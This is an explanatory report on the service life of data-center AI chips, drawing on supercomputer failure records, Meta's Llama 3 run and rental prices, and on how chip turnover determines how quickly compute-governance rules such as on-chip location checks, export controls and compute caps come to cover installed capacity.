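# How long AI chips stay in use, and how that affects when compute governance takes effect

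## AI chips and the rules that depend on them

Compute governance is the use of rules about computing power, or *compute*, to influence how people build and use artificial intelligence. This compute comes mostly from specialized chips in data centers, which owners replace over a period of years. Many proposed rules would apply only to chips that companies make or sell after a start date. Anyone judging such a rule therefore needs to know how much of the world's AI compute it would cover if it began today, and when it would cover the rest.

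The installed stock is all AI chips in working use, measured by their combined computing capacity. The older stock is the part that owners installed before a rule's start date. Coverage is the share of installed capacity that the rule applies to. Suppose a government required every AI chip sold from January 1 to carry a feature that reports its location. Coverage would start at zero and rise as owners added new chips and retired old ones. It could also jump if chipmakers managed a retrofit, meaning they added the feature to chips already in use, usually through software or firmware (the low-level code that controls the chip). Owners are now adding large amounts of capacity. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

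### Counting chips and computing power

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor designed or adapted for training and running AI models in data centers. Both tasks consist largely of multiplying and adding huge quantities of numbers in parallel, which AI chips do far faster than ordinary processors. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units), which were developed from chips for video graphics. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design AI chips; Google's is called the TPU. By late 2025 these five companies had delivered some 20 million chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Roughly half of those chips were Nvidia's, but they supplied more than 66 percent of the computing capacity, which is a good reason not to measure the stock by counting chips.

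The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication. FLOP counts an amount of work, such as the work of training a model. FLOP/s, operations per second, is a speed. To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. The method in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is to divide a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, then multiply by the number of chips. (The bits are the binary digits that hold each number. Fewer bits mean less precision and more speed.)

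The H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, a figure implied by the Huawei chip conversions in *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025). Nvidia rates its newest chip, Rubin, at 17,500 trillion, which is 8.75 times as fast, so 1,000 Rubin chips count as 8,750 H100-equivalents. An H100 running at its rated speed for a full day would perform about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP.

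These are specifications on paper, and the comparison depends on which one is used. At 16-bit precision, Nvidia rates Rubin at 4,000 trillion operations per second. The H100 manages about 1,000 trillion, by the rule of thumb that doubling the precision halves the speed. On that basis a Rubin chip is worth four H100s instead of nearly nine, and its weight in any estimate of coverage falls by about half. Memory and the links between chips also affect useful output. Epoch AI's *AI chips* (November 2026) reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times. A count in H100-equivalents may therefore understate how much of the useful work has already moved to new chips.

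### Nvidia's chip generations

Nvidia's data-center chips give the clearest picture of how fast the hardware changes.

| Generation | Chip | Release year | Rated speed (trillion operations per second) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volta | V100 | 2017 | 125 (16-bit) | 0.06 |
| Ampere | A100 | 2020 | 624 | 0.3 |
| Hopper | H100 | 2022 | about 2,000 | 1 |
| Blackwell | B200 | 2024 | about 5,000 | 2.5 |
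| Rubin | Rubin GPU | 2026 | 17,500 | 8.75 |

The speeds are for 8-bit numbers, except the V100's, which is the deep-learning speed Nvidia advertises. All are "dense" figures. For chips from the A100 onward, Nvidia often also quotes a speed twice as high, which applies only when a model's numbers include many zeros in a regular pattern that the chip can skip. The Blackwell speed is an estimate. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* put Rubin's 4-bit training speed at 35,000 trillion operations per second, 3.5 times Blackwell's, which implies that Blackwell performs about 10,000 trillion at 4 bits and roughly half as many at 8.

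The table shows a 140-fold gain from Volta to Rubin in nine years. A good part of that comes from the switch to less precise numbers, since the gain is 32-fold if every chip is measured at 16 bits. Epoch AI judges that designers had captured most of the easy gains from lower precision by 2025, so later generations may add H100-equivalents somewhat more slowly.

The generations in the table arrive every two or three years, but Nvidia now releases chips yearly by adding an upgraded version between generations. Blackwell Ultra, sold as the B300, came out in 2025, a year before Rubin. Buyers switched quickly, and by January 2026 the B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 less than a tenth, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). An upgraded Rubin should follow in 2027 and a generation named Feynman in 2028, though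 the schedule may slip. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, noted rumors that the next rack design had moved from 2027 to 2028. Nvidia said its roadmap was intact. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, promised "giant amounts" of Rubin machines but did not address the rumors.

The owner of a chip decides its refresh cycle, which is the time between installing the chip and replacing it with a newer one. Owners do not have to replace their chips every year, even when a new one is released every year. An owner with spare space and electricity may buy the new chip and keep the old one running.

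Rubin is early in its run. Nvidia had booked no Rubin sales by the end of its July 2026 quarter. The first production shipments brought in nearly $20 billion the next quarter, which ended October 25, and systems were running at Google, Microsoft and Oracle, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026). That was under a fifth of Nvidia's data-center revenue of $107.6 billion. In November, *後黃仁勳時代 Nvidia VR傳延後放量*, in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal (世界新聞網), reported industry talk that a memory shortage had pushed large-volume shipments into the first half of 2027. But in early December, Nvidia vice president Ian Buck said the company was producing more than 1,000 Rubin racks a month, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC*. At 72 chips to a rack, 1,000 racks is 72,000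 chips, or about 630,000 H100-equivalents. Both accounts may be true, because Rubin can ship in very large numbers and still be the smaller part of Nvidia's sales.

### Four lengths of life

Public estimates of how long an AI chip lasts vary widely, partly because people mean different things by the question. One popular claim is that chips under heavy use last "three years at most". A June 2026 blog post, *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced the claim to a tweet by an anonymous investor, who was quoting an unnamed architect at Google. The remark was about hardware wearing out, but critics of the AI industry now use it to argue that AI products will stop making financial sense.

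A chip's physical life is how long it works before it fails beyond repair. Its economic life is how long running it earns its owner more than the alternatives, including replacing it. A working chip can reach the end of its economic life when a newer one would do much more with the same electricity and floor space. It can also stay profitable for longer than expected. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, said in November 2026 that customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, Observer reported. Kress has an interest in making old Nvidia chips look durable, and "up to" gives only the largest increase. Even so, rising rents would be unlikely if a 2022 design were worn out or worthless by 2026.

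A chip's book life is the number of years over which a company spreads the chip's cost in its accounts. An H100 bought at its release price of $34,000 costs $8,500 a year on paper if the cost is spread evenly over four years, or about $5,700 a year over six. The chip can keep working after its book value reaches zero.

Frontier life is the time from a chip design's release to its last known use in training one of the largest AI models. For each design, Epoch AI found the last model trained on it that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when the model came out. Across five designs from the V100 onward, the median frontier life was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5. The sample is small, and it excludes designs used for a frontier model within the previous seven months. A recent design could therefore be included only if its frontier life had been short, which lowers the median.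 Epoch AI also measured to the model's publication, which can come weeks or months after training ends, and this raises the figure slightly. When Epoch AI counted all notable models instead of only the largest, the median fell to 2.1 years, mainly because the count then included many less popular designs, and individual lifespans ranged from 0.3 to 6.5 years.

If the H100 follows the 3.9-year median, its frontier life ends around 2026, when customers were paying more to keep renting Hopper chips. A rule aimed at the largest training runs could therefore cover most of them while a lot of older hardware was still in use elsewhere. For a rule aimed at all AI computing, the timing depends on the chips' economic and physical life, and book life is at best indirect evidence of either.

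### Why governments look to compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest early statement of the case for governing compute. Its nineteen authors came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, several universities and elsewhere, and they credited Tim Hwang with raising the subject in 2018. They began with the link between compute and capability. The compute used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010, much faster than chip performance per dollar improved, because developers kept buying more chips.

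They then argued that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Large installations are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, which makes it difficult to hide. Chips are also excludable, because two users cannot occupy the same chip at once and whoever holds it can lock others out, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm or dataset. Compute is quantifiable, since an inspector can count chips and look up their speeds. Chip production is also concentrated in a few firms. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, three companies make most of the memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the most advanced lithography machines. Cost also limits the number of buyers, since 100,000 H100s would cost $3.4 billion at their release price.

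These properties do not apply equally to new and old chips, which affects when rules take effect. A government can control chips that have not yet left the factory through the few companies that make them. Once the chips are sold, it has to apply the rule to their owners instead. In late 2024, *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned that neither exporters nor US officials had a reliable way of knowing who held AI chips after export. The problem is worst for small, scattered holdings, because a big data center remains visible however old its chips are.

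Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that governing AI through compute has limits. Better algorithms and hardware reduce the compute needed for a given capability, some dangerous specialized models need little compute, and controls give people a reason to evade them. They also disagreed among themselves about which of the mechanisms they described would be desirable.

### Four kinds of rule

Sastry and colleagues grouped possible measures by whether their purpose is to make AI development visible, allocate compute, or enforce limits. Sorting rules by what they act on is more useful for questions of timing.

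Some rules apply when a chip is made or sold. CNAS described several features that designers could build into chips. One checks a chip's location by timing its replies to distant servers. Another limits high-speed communication to a set number of chips, so that nobody can join them into a very large cluster. A third makes the chip slow down or stop when its license runs out. The University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence*, a summary of the Sastry paper, described a registry in which producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer, and acknowledged the risk of a black market in untraceable "ghost chips". Chips sold before such rules take effect lack the feature or the record, so unless they can be retrofitted, coverage grows only as new chips join the stock and old ones leave it.

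Other rules apply to the operator or the training run. A government might require cloud companies and AI developers to report large training runs, usually those above a set amount of compute, called a compute threshold. This requirement can cover training on any chip, including one bought years earlier. Chip turnover still matters because newer chips make a fixed threshold cheaper to cross. Epoch AI projects that regulators would have to handle a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

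Export controls require sellers to obtain a license before shipping certain chips to certain countries. Chips shipped before a control takes effect stay in use, so its effect grows as those chips age and the buyer cannot replace them with newer ones. An export control can also rely on a feature of the chip itself. CNAS proposed location checks largely to catch smuggling, and a control that depended on them would cover only the exported chips that had the feature.

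The last group limits total quantity. A government or a treaty might cap the compute that a company, a country or the world may hold, or stop the production of new AI chips. (Sastry and colleagues use "compute caps" more narrowly, for a physical limit on how many chips can connect to one another, which is a rule on the chip.) Turnover matters because a cap has to count older chips from its first day, while a production halt leaves them running until they fail or their owners retire them.

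## Measuring how long chips work and stay in service

The A100 came out in 2020 and the H100 in 2022, so nobody has yet tracked a large group of modern AI chips over their full lifespan. Estimates of physical life instead rely on failure records that cover a small part of a chip's life, and on a few older machines whose chips differ from today's. Published estimates range from under three years to more than nine, and much of that variation comes from analysts counting different things as failures.

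### From failure records to a lifespan

The simplest method is to divide the total time that all the chips spent running by the number of failures, which gives the mean time between failures, or MTBF. If 1,000 chips run for a year and there are 100 failures, the MTBF is ten years per chip and the yearly failure rate is 10 percent.

Reading a mean time between failures (MTBF) as a lifespan means assuming that every failure is permanent and that old chips fail at the same rate as new ones. If the failure rate is constant, the share of chips with no failure after t years is e^(−t/m), where m is the MTBF. With an MTBF of ten years, 61 percent of chips would run for five years without failing. Half would have failed within seven years, so even under these assumptions a typical chip would not last the full ten.

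The first assumption is nearly always wrong, because failure records include interruptions, repairable faults and permanent losses. An interruption stops the work, which resumes on the same chip after a restart or reset. A repairable fault takes the chip out of service until a technician fixes or replaces a part, such as a cable or connector. After a permanent loss, the owner has to discard the chip or send it back. Only permanent losses end a chip's physical life, and operators seldom publish how many they have.

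These counts differed widely on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of its records, from January 2022 to May 2024. The machine had 1,168 Nvidia GPUs: 400 A40s (a lighter chip of the A100's generation), 448 A100s and 320 H100s that were still in early deployment. Errors on NVLink, the connection between GPUs in the same server, occurred every 6.9 hours across the machine. At that rate there would be about 3,000 over the study, or more than two for every GPU. A reset or reboot clears this kind of error, so counting each one as a dead chip would greatly overstate how many GPUs needed replacing. In a third of cases, the affected job even finished normally.

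Other errors on Delta were more disruptive but didn't permanently disable the chip. The least reliable part was a small helper processor on the GPU. When it failed, the job on that GPU almost always failed too, and engineers had to reboot the server. One such incident kept a server out of use for 23 hours. On average, servers were available 99.5 percent of the time, with about seven minutes of downtime a day. This downtime affects how many spare servers an operator needs to buy (Cui and colleagues estimated 5 to 20 percent), but a chip that is down for seven minutes a day could still work for a decade.

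Memory faults are a closer measure of wear. GPUs automatically correct a single wrong bit, but their correction code can't repair two wrong bits together, known as a double-bit error. When this happens on an A100 or H100, the GPU replaces the faulty row of memory with a spare, until the spares for that part of the memory run out. Delta's engineers watched for GPUs that had run out and replaced those that kept reporting the problem. Older GPUs lacked these defenses. Failure rates from different generations are therefore hard to compare, because a double-bit error that would have counted as a failure ten years ago may now use up one spare row.

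Commercial operators see the same gap between errors and losses. *Keeping 20k GPUs healthy*, by the engineer who posts as thundergolfer, reports that critical errors, which force the operator to reset the GPU and restart the program, occurred about every 65 days per A100 and every 50 days per H100. Only a minority appeared to be permanent hardware problems. If every critical error had destroyed the chip, the company would have had to replace each H100 about seven times a year. Some of the errors may not have been hardware problems, since a user's faulty program can also trigger Nvidia's error codes. Cui and colleagues left out two codes for that reason.

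### Titan's GPUs

The best-documented group of aging GPUs belonged to Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Titan had 18,688 Nvidia K20 GPUs and ran from 2012 until the laboratory shut it down in August 2019 (HPCwire, *OLCF Bids Farewell to Its Titan Supercomputer*, 2019). The main study of these GPUs, *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020), analyzed more than 100,000 years of combined GPU running time.

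Titan's GPUs began to fail in 2016 because corrosion was destroying a resistor on the circuit board, not because of general aging, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's research summary, *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*. The laboratory had already reworked the GPUs' mechanical assembly twice, and then had to rework the boards too. A chip's physical life can thus depend on a small, cheap component near it that has nothing to do with its computing speed. With a better resistor, Titan's GPUs might have lasted much longer.

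*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 30,000 GPUs passed through Titan's 18,688 positions. Of these, 19,319 belonged to an older batch, first installed before 2016. In that batch, 4,220 GPUs (22 percent) failed, 3,093 with a double-bit error and 1,127 by losing contact with the host processor. The other 15,099 had not failed when last observed. The newer batch had hardly any failures, and Min and colleagues left it out because the two batches failed in different ways.

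Many of Titan's GPUs left the machine early, so we can't conclude that 78 percent of them could last seven years. The laboratory installed more than 11,000 replacements, but only about 4,200 GPUs had failed in either of these ways, so it must have removed thousands that had not. Statisticians call the records of such GPUs censored, because they show only the minimum time each GPU could have lasted.

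The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for patients who leave a trial, deals with this problem. It calculates the share of chips that survive each period among those still under observation, then multiplies the shares. Suppose 100 chips start and 5 fail in the first year. The owner then removes 45 working chips, and 5 of the remaining 50 fail in the second year. Survival to the end of year two is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5 percent. Counting 10 failures among the original 100 chips would instead give 90 percent. The method assumes that the owner did not selectively remove the chips most likely to fail. If Oak Ridge replaced suspect boards first, Oak Ridge's survival curves are somewhat too high, unless the analysts corrected for this.

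The blog post *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* takes its survival figures for Titan's GPUs from the published curves. Each Titan cabinet held three stacked cages of GPUs, with cold air blown in from below. In the bottom cage, more than 95 percent of GPUs survived three years. At six years, survival was above 90 percent in that cage's coolest positions and above 60 percent in its warmest. GPUs in the top cage did worse, and *SSH-Net* (2026), a later reanalysis of the same data, confirms this. Oak Ridge also found that GPUs that did more work failed more often. Heat and heavy use do shorten a GPU's life, but most GPUs in Titan's bottom cage still lasted more than three years.

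Epoch AI cites the Titan study for a much lower MTBF of 2.9 years per GPU, and dates the study to 2017, although it appeared in November 2020. That figure is inconsistent with the failure counts. At one failure per 2.9 years, 100,000 GPU-years would have produced about 34,000 failures, eight times as many as Min and colleagues counted in the older batch.

Including the newer batch's running time could make Titan's GPUs look more reliable than they were, so this estimate excludes it. That batch had about 11,000 GPUs, none of which could have served for more than about 3.6 years, so the older batch must have run for at least 60,000 GPU-years, or at least 14 GPU-years per failure. The 2.9-year figure is a poor estimate of how long a Titan GPU lasted. It may include repeated faults on the same GPU, or kinds of fault that Min and colleagues did not study.

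The 14-year figure is also a poor estimate of lifespan, because Titan's failure rate was far from constant. Failures from lost contact were most common when the chips were about 3.5 years old. Double-bit errors had two peaks, one near the same age, so Min and colleagues suspected two separate causes. An analyst who studied only Titan's first two years would have seen few failures and predicted a very long life.

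### Meta's Llama 3 run

The most widely cited failure data for a modern chip come from Meta, which trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days of that training, Epoch AI counts 268 GPU-related failures in Meta's report. The division is:

16,384 GPUs × 54 days ÷ 268 failures ≈ 3,300 days per failure, or about nine years.

The yearly failure rate is therefore about 11 percent. Shilov's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* gives 9 percent for the same run because it counts only the 148 failures of the GPU itself and the 72 of its memory. Shilov triples this to estimate that 27 percent of GPUs would fail within three years. At a constant rate the share would be nearer 24 percent, because tripling counts GPUs that fail more than once each time they fail.

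The same data show why people who work with large clusters describe GPUs as fragile. In a cluster of 16,384 GPUs, a nine-year MTBF per GPU means a GPU-related failure about every five hours, and each failure may stop a training run that uses all the chips together. Engineers therefore see frequent failures even though nearly every GPU gets through the two months without a fault.

Epoch AI treats both its Titan and its Llama figures as lower bounds on lifespan, because the failures were not necessarily fatal. This reasoning is sound, but only up to a point. If only one in four of Meta's 268 failures had destroyed a GPU, random failures alone would give GPUs an average life of 36 years. Nobody expects a GPU to last that long, so slow wear or the owner's decision to retire it would limit its life instead.

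But the Llama figure is a lower bound only if H100s do not fail more often as they age, and 54 days is too short a period to show whether they do. Titan's GPUs failed more often once the corrosion had gone far enough. The figure may also be wrong in the other direction, because new clusters tend to have manufacturing and assembly faults (Cui and colleagues list bad installation among the causes of NVLink errors) that become rarer as technicians find and fix them. If many of Meta's 268 failures came from such faults, the rate in the following years would be lower than 11 percent. Records from H100s in their fourth or fifth year would settle the question, and some H100s are now old enough for such records to exist.

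### Where "one to three years" came from

The claim that AI chips wear out in one to three years has much weaker support than either of these records. It comes from an anonymous tweet in October 2024, which showed a screenshot of remarks by a person described as a principal architect for generative AI at Alphabet, Google's parent company. *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* argues, based on similar screenshots from the same account, that this one probably came from Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders hundreds of dollars an hour to answer investors' questions. If so, the source had a reason to sound certain.

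Shilov's article for Tom's Hardware gave the claim a much larger audience. He wrote that he could not verify the speaker's identity, but found the claim plausible because modern GPUs give off 700 watts of heat or more. A Google spokesperson told Network World (*Do data center CPUs have shorter lifespans?*) that the comments were inaccurate and described the company's experience with Nvidia GPUs as "consistent with industry standards". The statement gave no failure rate, and Google has an interest in reassuring its cloud customers. Still, the denial carries some weight because Google is the only company the anonymous speaker could have been describing from experience.

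Later writers left out the doubts. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* presented three years as typical and five as the maximum for a lightly used GPU. In *Lifespan of AI Chips*, published by a Princeton research center about a year after the tweet, Kshirsagar wrote that technical analyses had "converged" on one to three years. His only source on physical wear was the unnamed architect. His other argument, that faster chips make old ones unprofitable, is about economic life. The articles repeating the figure don't add evidence for it, because they all trace back to one screenshot.

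Meta's data allow a rough test of the claim. If H100s lasted two years on average and failed at a constant rate, about 1,200 of the 16,384 in Meta's 54-day run would have failed permanently. Meta had 268 GPU-related failures, including those that did not destroy the chip. Those chips were new, so the data do not rule out sudden wear-out in the second or third year, but evidence from older chips counts against it. In February 2026, the head of Amazon's cloud business said that it had never retired an A100 server, and the first A100s were by then more than five years old. Amazon may have replaced individual GPUs inside those servers, perhaps from a stock of spares, so the remark does not prove that every A100 survived. Still, the remark would be surprising if A100s routinely failed at three years.

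Google has made an even stronger claim about its own chips, saying that eight-year-old TPUs are running at "100% utilization". This is good evidence that a data-center AI chip can work for eight years and that somebody still wants the computing power. It does not show how many TPUs of that age are left or how long they last on average, because the remaining chips could be fully busy even if half the fleet were gone. Google also designs the chip, the server and the cooling together, which other owners cannot do, so their chips may not last as long.

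Smaller pieces of evidence support this. The blog post that traced the quotation cites a forum commenter who said an academic cluster had lost less than 20 percent of its GPUs in six years. It also found no sign that Oak Ridge had to replace the 27,000 V100s in Summit, Titan's successor, which ran from 2018 to 2024.

The heat argument still deserves some weight. An H100 can draw 700 watts and its Blackwell successors up to 1,000, and both Titan studies tie failures to poor cooling. The Delta data is not much help in testing the argument, because Delta's A100s were busy only about half the time, while the architect was talking about 60 to 70 percent, without explaining what he was measuring. But data centers mostly keep their chips on, and Jon Peddie, a graphics-industry analyst, told Network World that switching a chip on and off does more harm than running it steadily, because the changes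 in temperature strain its connections.

### How long chips stay in service

CNN's *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) cites several experts who estimate that a chip spends 18 months to three years training large language models, then several more years on lighter work. Many people probably have this training period in mind when they say that AI chips last three years.

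Epoch AI put the median frontier life of the V100 and later designs at 3.9 years. This looks longer than the experts' estimate because frontier life is counted from a design's release, and owners keep buying the design for years afterward. If a developer bought A100s two years after their release and last trained a leading model on them two years after that, the design would have a frontier life of four years, but those particular chips would have spent only two years at the frontier.

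Epoch AI began with 149 frontier models and the 14 commercial chip designs that developers trained them on. It excluded two designs that developers had used for frontier training within the previous seven months. It chose that cutoff because 95 percent of the gaps between consecutive frontier training runs on the same design were shorter. Developers have probably stopped training frontier models on a design that has been absent for longer, although they could still return to it.

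The seven designs older than the V100 had a median frontier life of 2.6 years, with a range of 0.6 to 3.7 years. This does not necessarily mean that chips now stay useful for longer. Before the V100, developers spread their work over many kinds of chip, and each design trained an average of only 2.1 frontier models, compared with 9.3 for later designs. With so few models per design, the date of the last one depends largely on chance. The later designs are a better guide to current practice, although there are few of them.

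Some of the dates may also be wrong, because Epoch AI did not know which chip the developer had used for 24 of 88 frontier models. It found that 15 of these could not affect the result, whichever plausible chip was used. The other nine could lengthen a design's estimated life if the developer used an old chip.

The best evidence of how long chips stay in any kind of service comes from whole supercomputers. Titan ran for almost seven years and Summit for about six. Titan still worked when Oak Ridge shut it down. According to *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, the laboratory could have kept it running but got more from spending the money and staff time on newer hardware. Owners of AI chips face the same choice, and rising rents for old chips can lead them to keep those chips in service.

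A machine can stay in service longer than the chips inside it. The 30,000 GPUs that passed through Titan ran for a total of 100,000 GPU-years, an average of little more than three years each, mainly because the laboratory replaced so many partway through. A chip can also outlast its first machine, if the owner sells it and someone else installs it. Epoch AI says that clusters going offline are harder to track than new ones starting up, and that its data probably count some second-hand chips twice. If a rule covers only new chips, an older chip that is resold is still part of the installed stock and still lacks the required feature, and its new owner may be harder to find.

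### Lifespans to use in a forecast

Anyone forecasting the installed stock has to assume a lifespan. Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's installed capacity assumes that GPU lifespans are normally distributed, with a mean of five years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years. The mean is based on the geometric mean (5.2) of two figures, about three years for Titan and nine for Llama 3, and the Titan figure is doubtful. The standard deviation comes from the research group AI Impacts. Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI gives a likely range of three to six years in its chip sales data, and the chip analyst Dylan Patel uses five years when he calculates the cost of an H100, according to the research notes *GPU Useful Life*.

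The GATE model, which simulates how automation by AI might change the economy, instead removes 30 percent of the computing stock every year. (Epoch AI's installed-capacity estimate also contains a 30 percent figure, but for the yearly fall in GPU prices.) With a fixed percentage, the modeler doesn't need to know how old the chips are, but it implies that many chips disappear when nearly new. The table compares both assumptions with a constant failure rate based on Meta's Llama run.

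| Years after installation | Epoch AI: mean 5 years, standard deviation 1.5 | GATE: 30 percent lost each year | No GPU-related failure yet, at an MTBF of 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99% | 70% | 89% |
| 2 | 98% | 49% | 80% |
| 3 | 91% | 34% | 72% |
| 5 | 50% | 17% | 57% |
| 8 | 2% | 6% | 41% |

The GATE column nearly matches a constant failure rate with Epoch AI's 2.9-year MTBF for Titan. That is much too fast for physical failure. Meta's H100s had GPU-related failures at a rate of 11 percent a year, even counting every recoverable fault, and more than 95 percent of the GPUs in Titan's bottom cage still worked after three years. A 30 percent yearly loss could make sense if it also covers retirement and declining value, but the stock of chips that predates a rule does not shrink just because those chips are worth less.

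Epoch AI's curve fits the first three years well but then seems to underestimate how long chips last. It would leave half of chips at five years, but when Amazon's A100 servers were that old, the company said it had not retired any. At the age of Google's oldest TPUs, the curve would leave only one chip in 50.

Epoch AI's estimate of total computing capacity depends little on how long chips last, because most capacity is new. When Epoch changed the mean lifespan to three years and then to nine, capacity still grew by a factor of 2.3 a year, and the total moved only between 3 × 10^21 and 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Lifespan matters much more for how many of the chips in place when a rule begins are still working years later. Assuming for simplicity that all of them were new that day, 9 percent would still be working after five years if the mean lifespan were three years, and more than 99 percent if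 it were nine.

The evidence supports a typical physical life of about five to nine years for a data-center AI chip with adequate cooling. The low end allows for chips that run hotter than Titan's and for hidden defects like those in Titan's resistors. The high end is close to the age of the oldest chips known to be in heavy use, but no published record tracks a large group of chips for that long. Three years is a plausible pessimistic case for a badly cooled cluster or a faulty product line. Time in service also depends on whether the owner keeps a working chip. Epoch AI's range of three to six years in service is a reasonable starting point, although Titan, Google's TPUs and Amazon's A100s suggest that the maximum is more than six.

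## Deciding when to replace a working chip

An owner of working AI chips has to decide, as Oak Ridge did with Titan, whether newer hardware would be a better use of the money. The decision depends on rents, power use and purchase prices, and especially on whether the owner has spare electricity.

### The replacement rule

An owner with spare power and space should keep an old chip as long as its hourly revenue exceeds its running costs (electricity, cooling, maintenance and space), unless a buyer offers more than the chip would earn over its remaining life after those costs. The original purchase price is irrelevant because the owner has already spent that money.

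Where power is limited, an old chip takes up electricity that a newer one could use. The owner then has to compare the two per kilowatt, and replacement pays if:

R(new) − C(new) − K(new) > R(old) − C(old)

R is revenue per hour and C is running cost per hour, both for each kilowatt of power. K is the new chip's capital cost, which includes its purchase price, its share of the server and network costs, and interest, spread over the hours the owner expects to use it. Taxes can change K considerably. The old chip has no K because its owner has already paid for it.

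Running costs mostly scale with power draw, so C is about the same on both sides and cancels out. The decision then depends on whether the new chip's extra revenue per kilowatt exceeds its capital cost.

### An H100 against a B300

The B300, Nvidia's upgraded Blackwell chip, is a realistic replacement for an H100. *NVIDIA H100 SXM*, a data page from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, lists an H100's power draw as 700 watts alone and 1.37 kilowatts with its share of the host computer, network and cooling. SemiAnalysis estimates that owning and running an H100 costs a neocloud, a company that mainly rents out AI chips, $1.55 an hour in total. Its *NVIDIA B300* page lists 1.9 kilowatts for a B300 with its share of the same equipment, and a total cost of $2.52 an hour.

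Those totals include capital cost. To separate it from running cost, this example assumes that each kilowatt costs 10 cents an hour for electricity and 22 cents for hosting, maintenance and staff, or 32 cents in total. The rents are the on-demand list prices that the neocloud Nebius introduced on October 1, 2026, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

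| | H100 | B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Power per chip, all included | 1.37 kW | 1.9 kW |
| Total ownership cost per hour | $1.55 | $2.52 |
| Running cost per hour (assumed) | $0.44 | $0.61 |
| Capital cost per hour (the remainder) | $1.11, already spent | $1.91 |
| Rent per hour | $4.50 | $9.50 |
| Rent per hour for each kilowatt | $3.28 | $5.00 |

Paying off a B300 and its share of the server and network over five years would cost about $16,700 a year, or roughly $84,000 in total, including interest.

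If the data center has spare power, the owner should keep the H100, which earns $4.50 an hour and costs 44 cents to run. Switching it off would make sense only if its rent fell by 90 percent. If there is no spare power, the owner should replace the H100, because it brings in $2.96 an hour per kilowatt after running costs, while the B300 brings in $3.67 after both running and capital costs. In a one-megawatt hall, replacing 730 H100s with 526 B300s would gain the owner about $6.2 million a year. Both results assume that customers rent the chips every hour at the list price, which is too optimistic for either chip.

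The second answer is most likely to change if the B300's rent falls relative to the H100's. If the H100 still rents for $4.50, the B300 has to rent for at least $8.15 to justify the replacement, so a 14 percent cut in the B300's rent would make it better to keep the H100. The B300's capital cost would have to rise by 70 percent to have the same effect. Doubling the price of electricity would not change the answer, because it adds the same amount per kilowatt for both chips.

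In spring 2026, by contrast, an owner short of power should have kept its H100s, even if new chips had been easy to get. The H100 rented for about $2.80 an hour on SemiAnalysis's composite index, so a B300 would have had to rent for about $5.80 to justify replacing it. The B200, which matches the B300 at 8-bit and 16-bit work, rented for $3.68 in April. The comparison with October is rough, because the spring prices are averages across many providers and the October prices come from one company's list.

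Switching also has costs that the formula leaves out. The owner loses about $2,160 of H100 income per kilowatt for each month the hall stands idle, which is about as much as replacing the chips gains in four months. The owner may also have promised the H100s to a customer, or face a long wait for new chips.

### H100 rents since 2023

The rule predicts that owners will keep H100s while rents stay well above running costs, and rents have done so throughout. The table shows two SemiAnalysis series, in dollars per chip per hour. The first is the range of the middle half of one-year contract prices. The second is the average price across clouds, neoclouds and online marketplaces. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes how this average is calculated.

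| Period | One-year contracts | Composite index |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 2.65–3.30 | 6.62 |
| First quarter of 2024 | 2.50–3.10 | 5.78 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.90–2.10 | 3.91 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 1.80–2.10 | 3.34 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 2.84 |
| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 | 2.82 |
| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | 2.80 |

The figures usually quoted for one-year contracts are midpoints, which rose almost 40 percent, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Even the $1.70 low was nearly four times the running cost in the example.

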